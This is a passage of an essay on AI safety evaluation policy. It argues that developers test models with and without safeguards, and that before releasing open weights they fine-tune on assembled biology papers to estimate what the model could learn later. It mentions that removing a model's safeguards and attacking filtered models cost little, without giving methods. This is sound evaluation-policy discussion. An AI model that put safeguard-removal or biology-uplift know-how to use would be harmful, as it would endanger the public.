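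In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for closed models. They surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that few companies had tested a model both with and without its safeguards, and that independent evaluators mostly had access only to the protected version. The second draft of the EU Code would have required companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. Some companies have improved since then. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

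Testing a model both with and without its safeguards still doesn't cover what it could learn later. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a model is probably safe to release with open weights if it shows no dangerous capability without its safeguards and reliably refuses dangerous requests with them. They reason that it would remain safe even if someone removed the safeguards. That holds for what the model already knows, but anyone with the weights can also train it on papers that the test didn't include. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that testers can't always draw out everything a model can do, but that is a separate problem from what the model could learn from new papers.

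Cost is a good reason not to test the whole grid, but a weak reason not to test a few generous cells. The attacks on filtered models cost less than $100 each. Training a model of Kimi K3's size on the same biology papers would cost much more, but still only a small fraction of what such a model costs to develop. Most of the effort would go into assembling a good corpus, which the developer could reuse for its next model.

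The objection about exaggeration is stronger, but it concerns how people interpret the score. A developer can report that a model reaches 72% with the papers and a day of training, and separately estimate how much this helps a person who could read the papers anyway or train another public model on them. Leaving out the score wouldn't make that estimate more accurate.

How much testing is reasonable depends mainly on what users can do with the model. If they can only send prompts and documents to a closed model, its developer needs a strong open-book test with the safeguards removed. Shah and colleagues' warning about wasted effort applies to elaborate fine-tuning beyond that, unless theft of the weights is a serious possibility. If users can fine-tune the model through a service, the developer needs to test fine-tuning too, though it can still withdraw the service. Before publishing the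 weights, the developer should train the model on the best corpus it can assemble and let it consult the same documents during the test, because it can't withdraw the model if someone else later does the same and gets a worse result.
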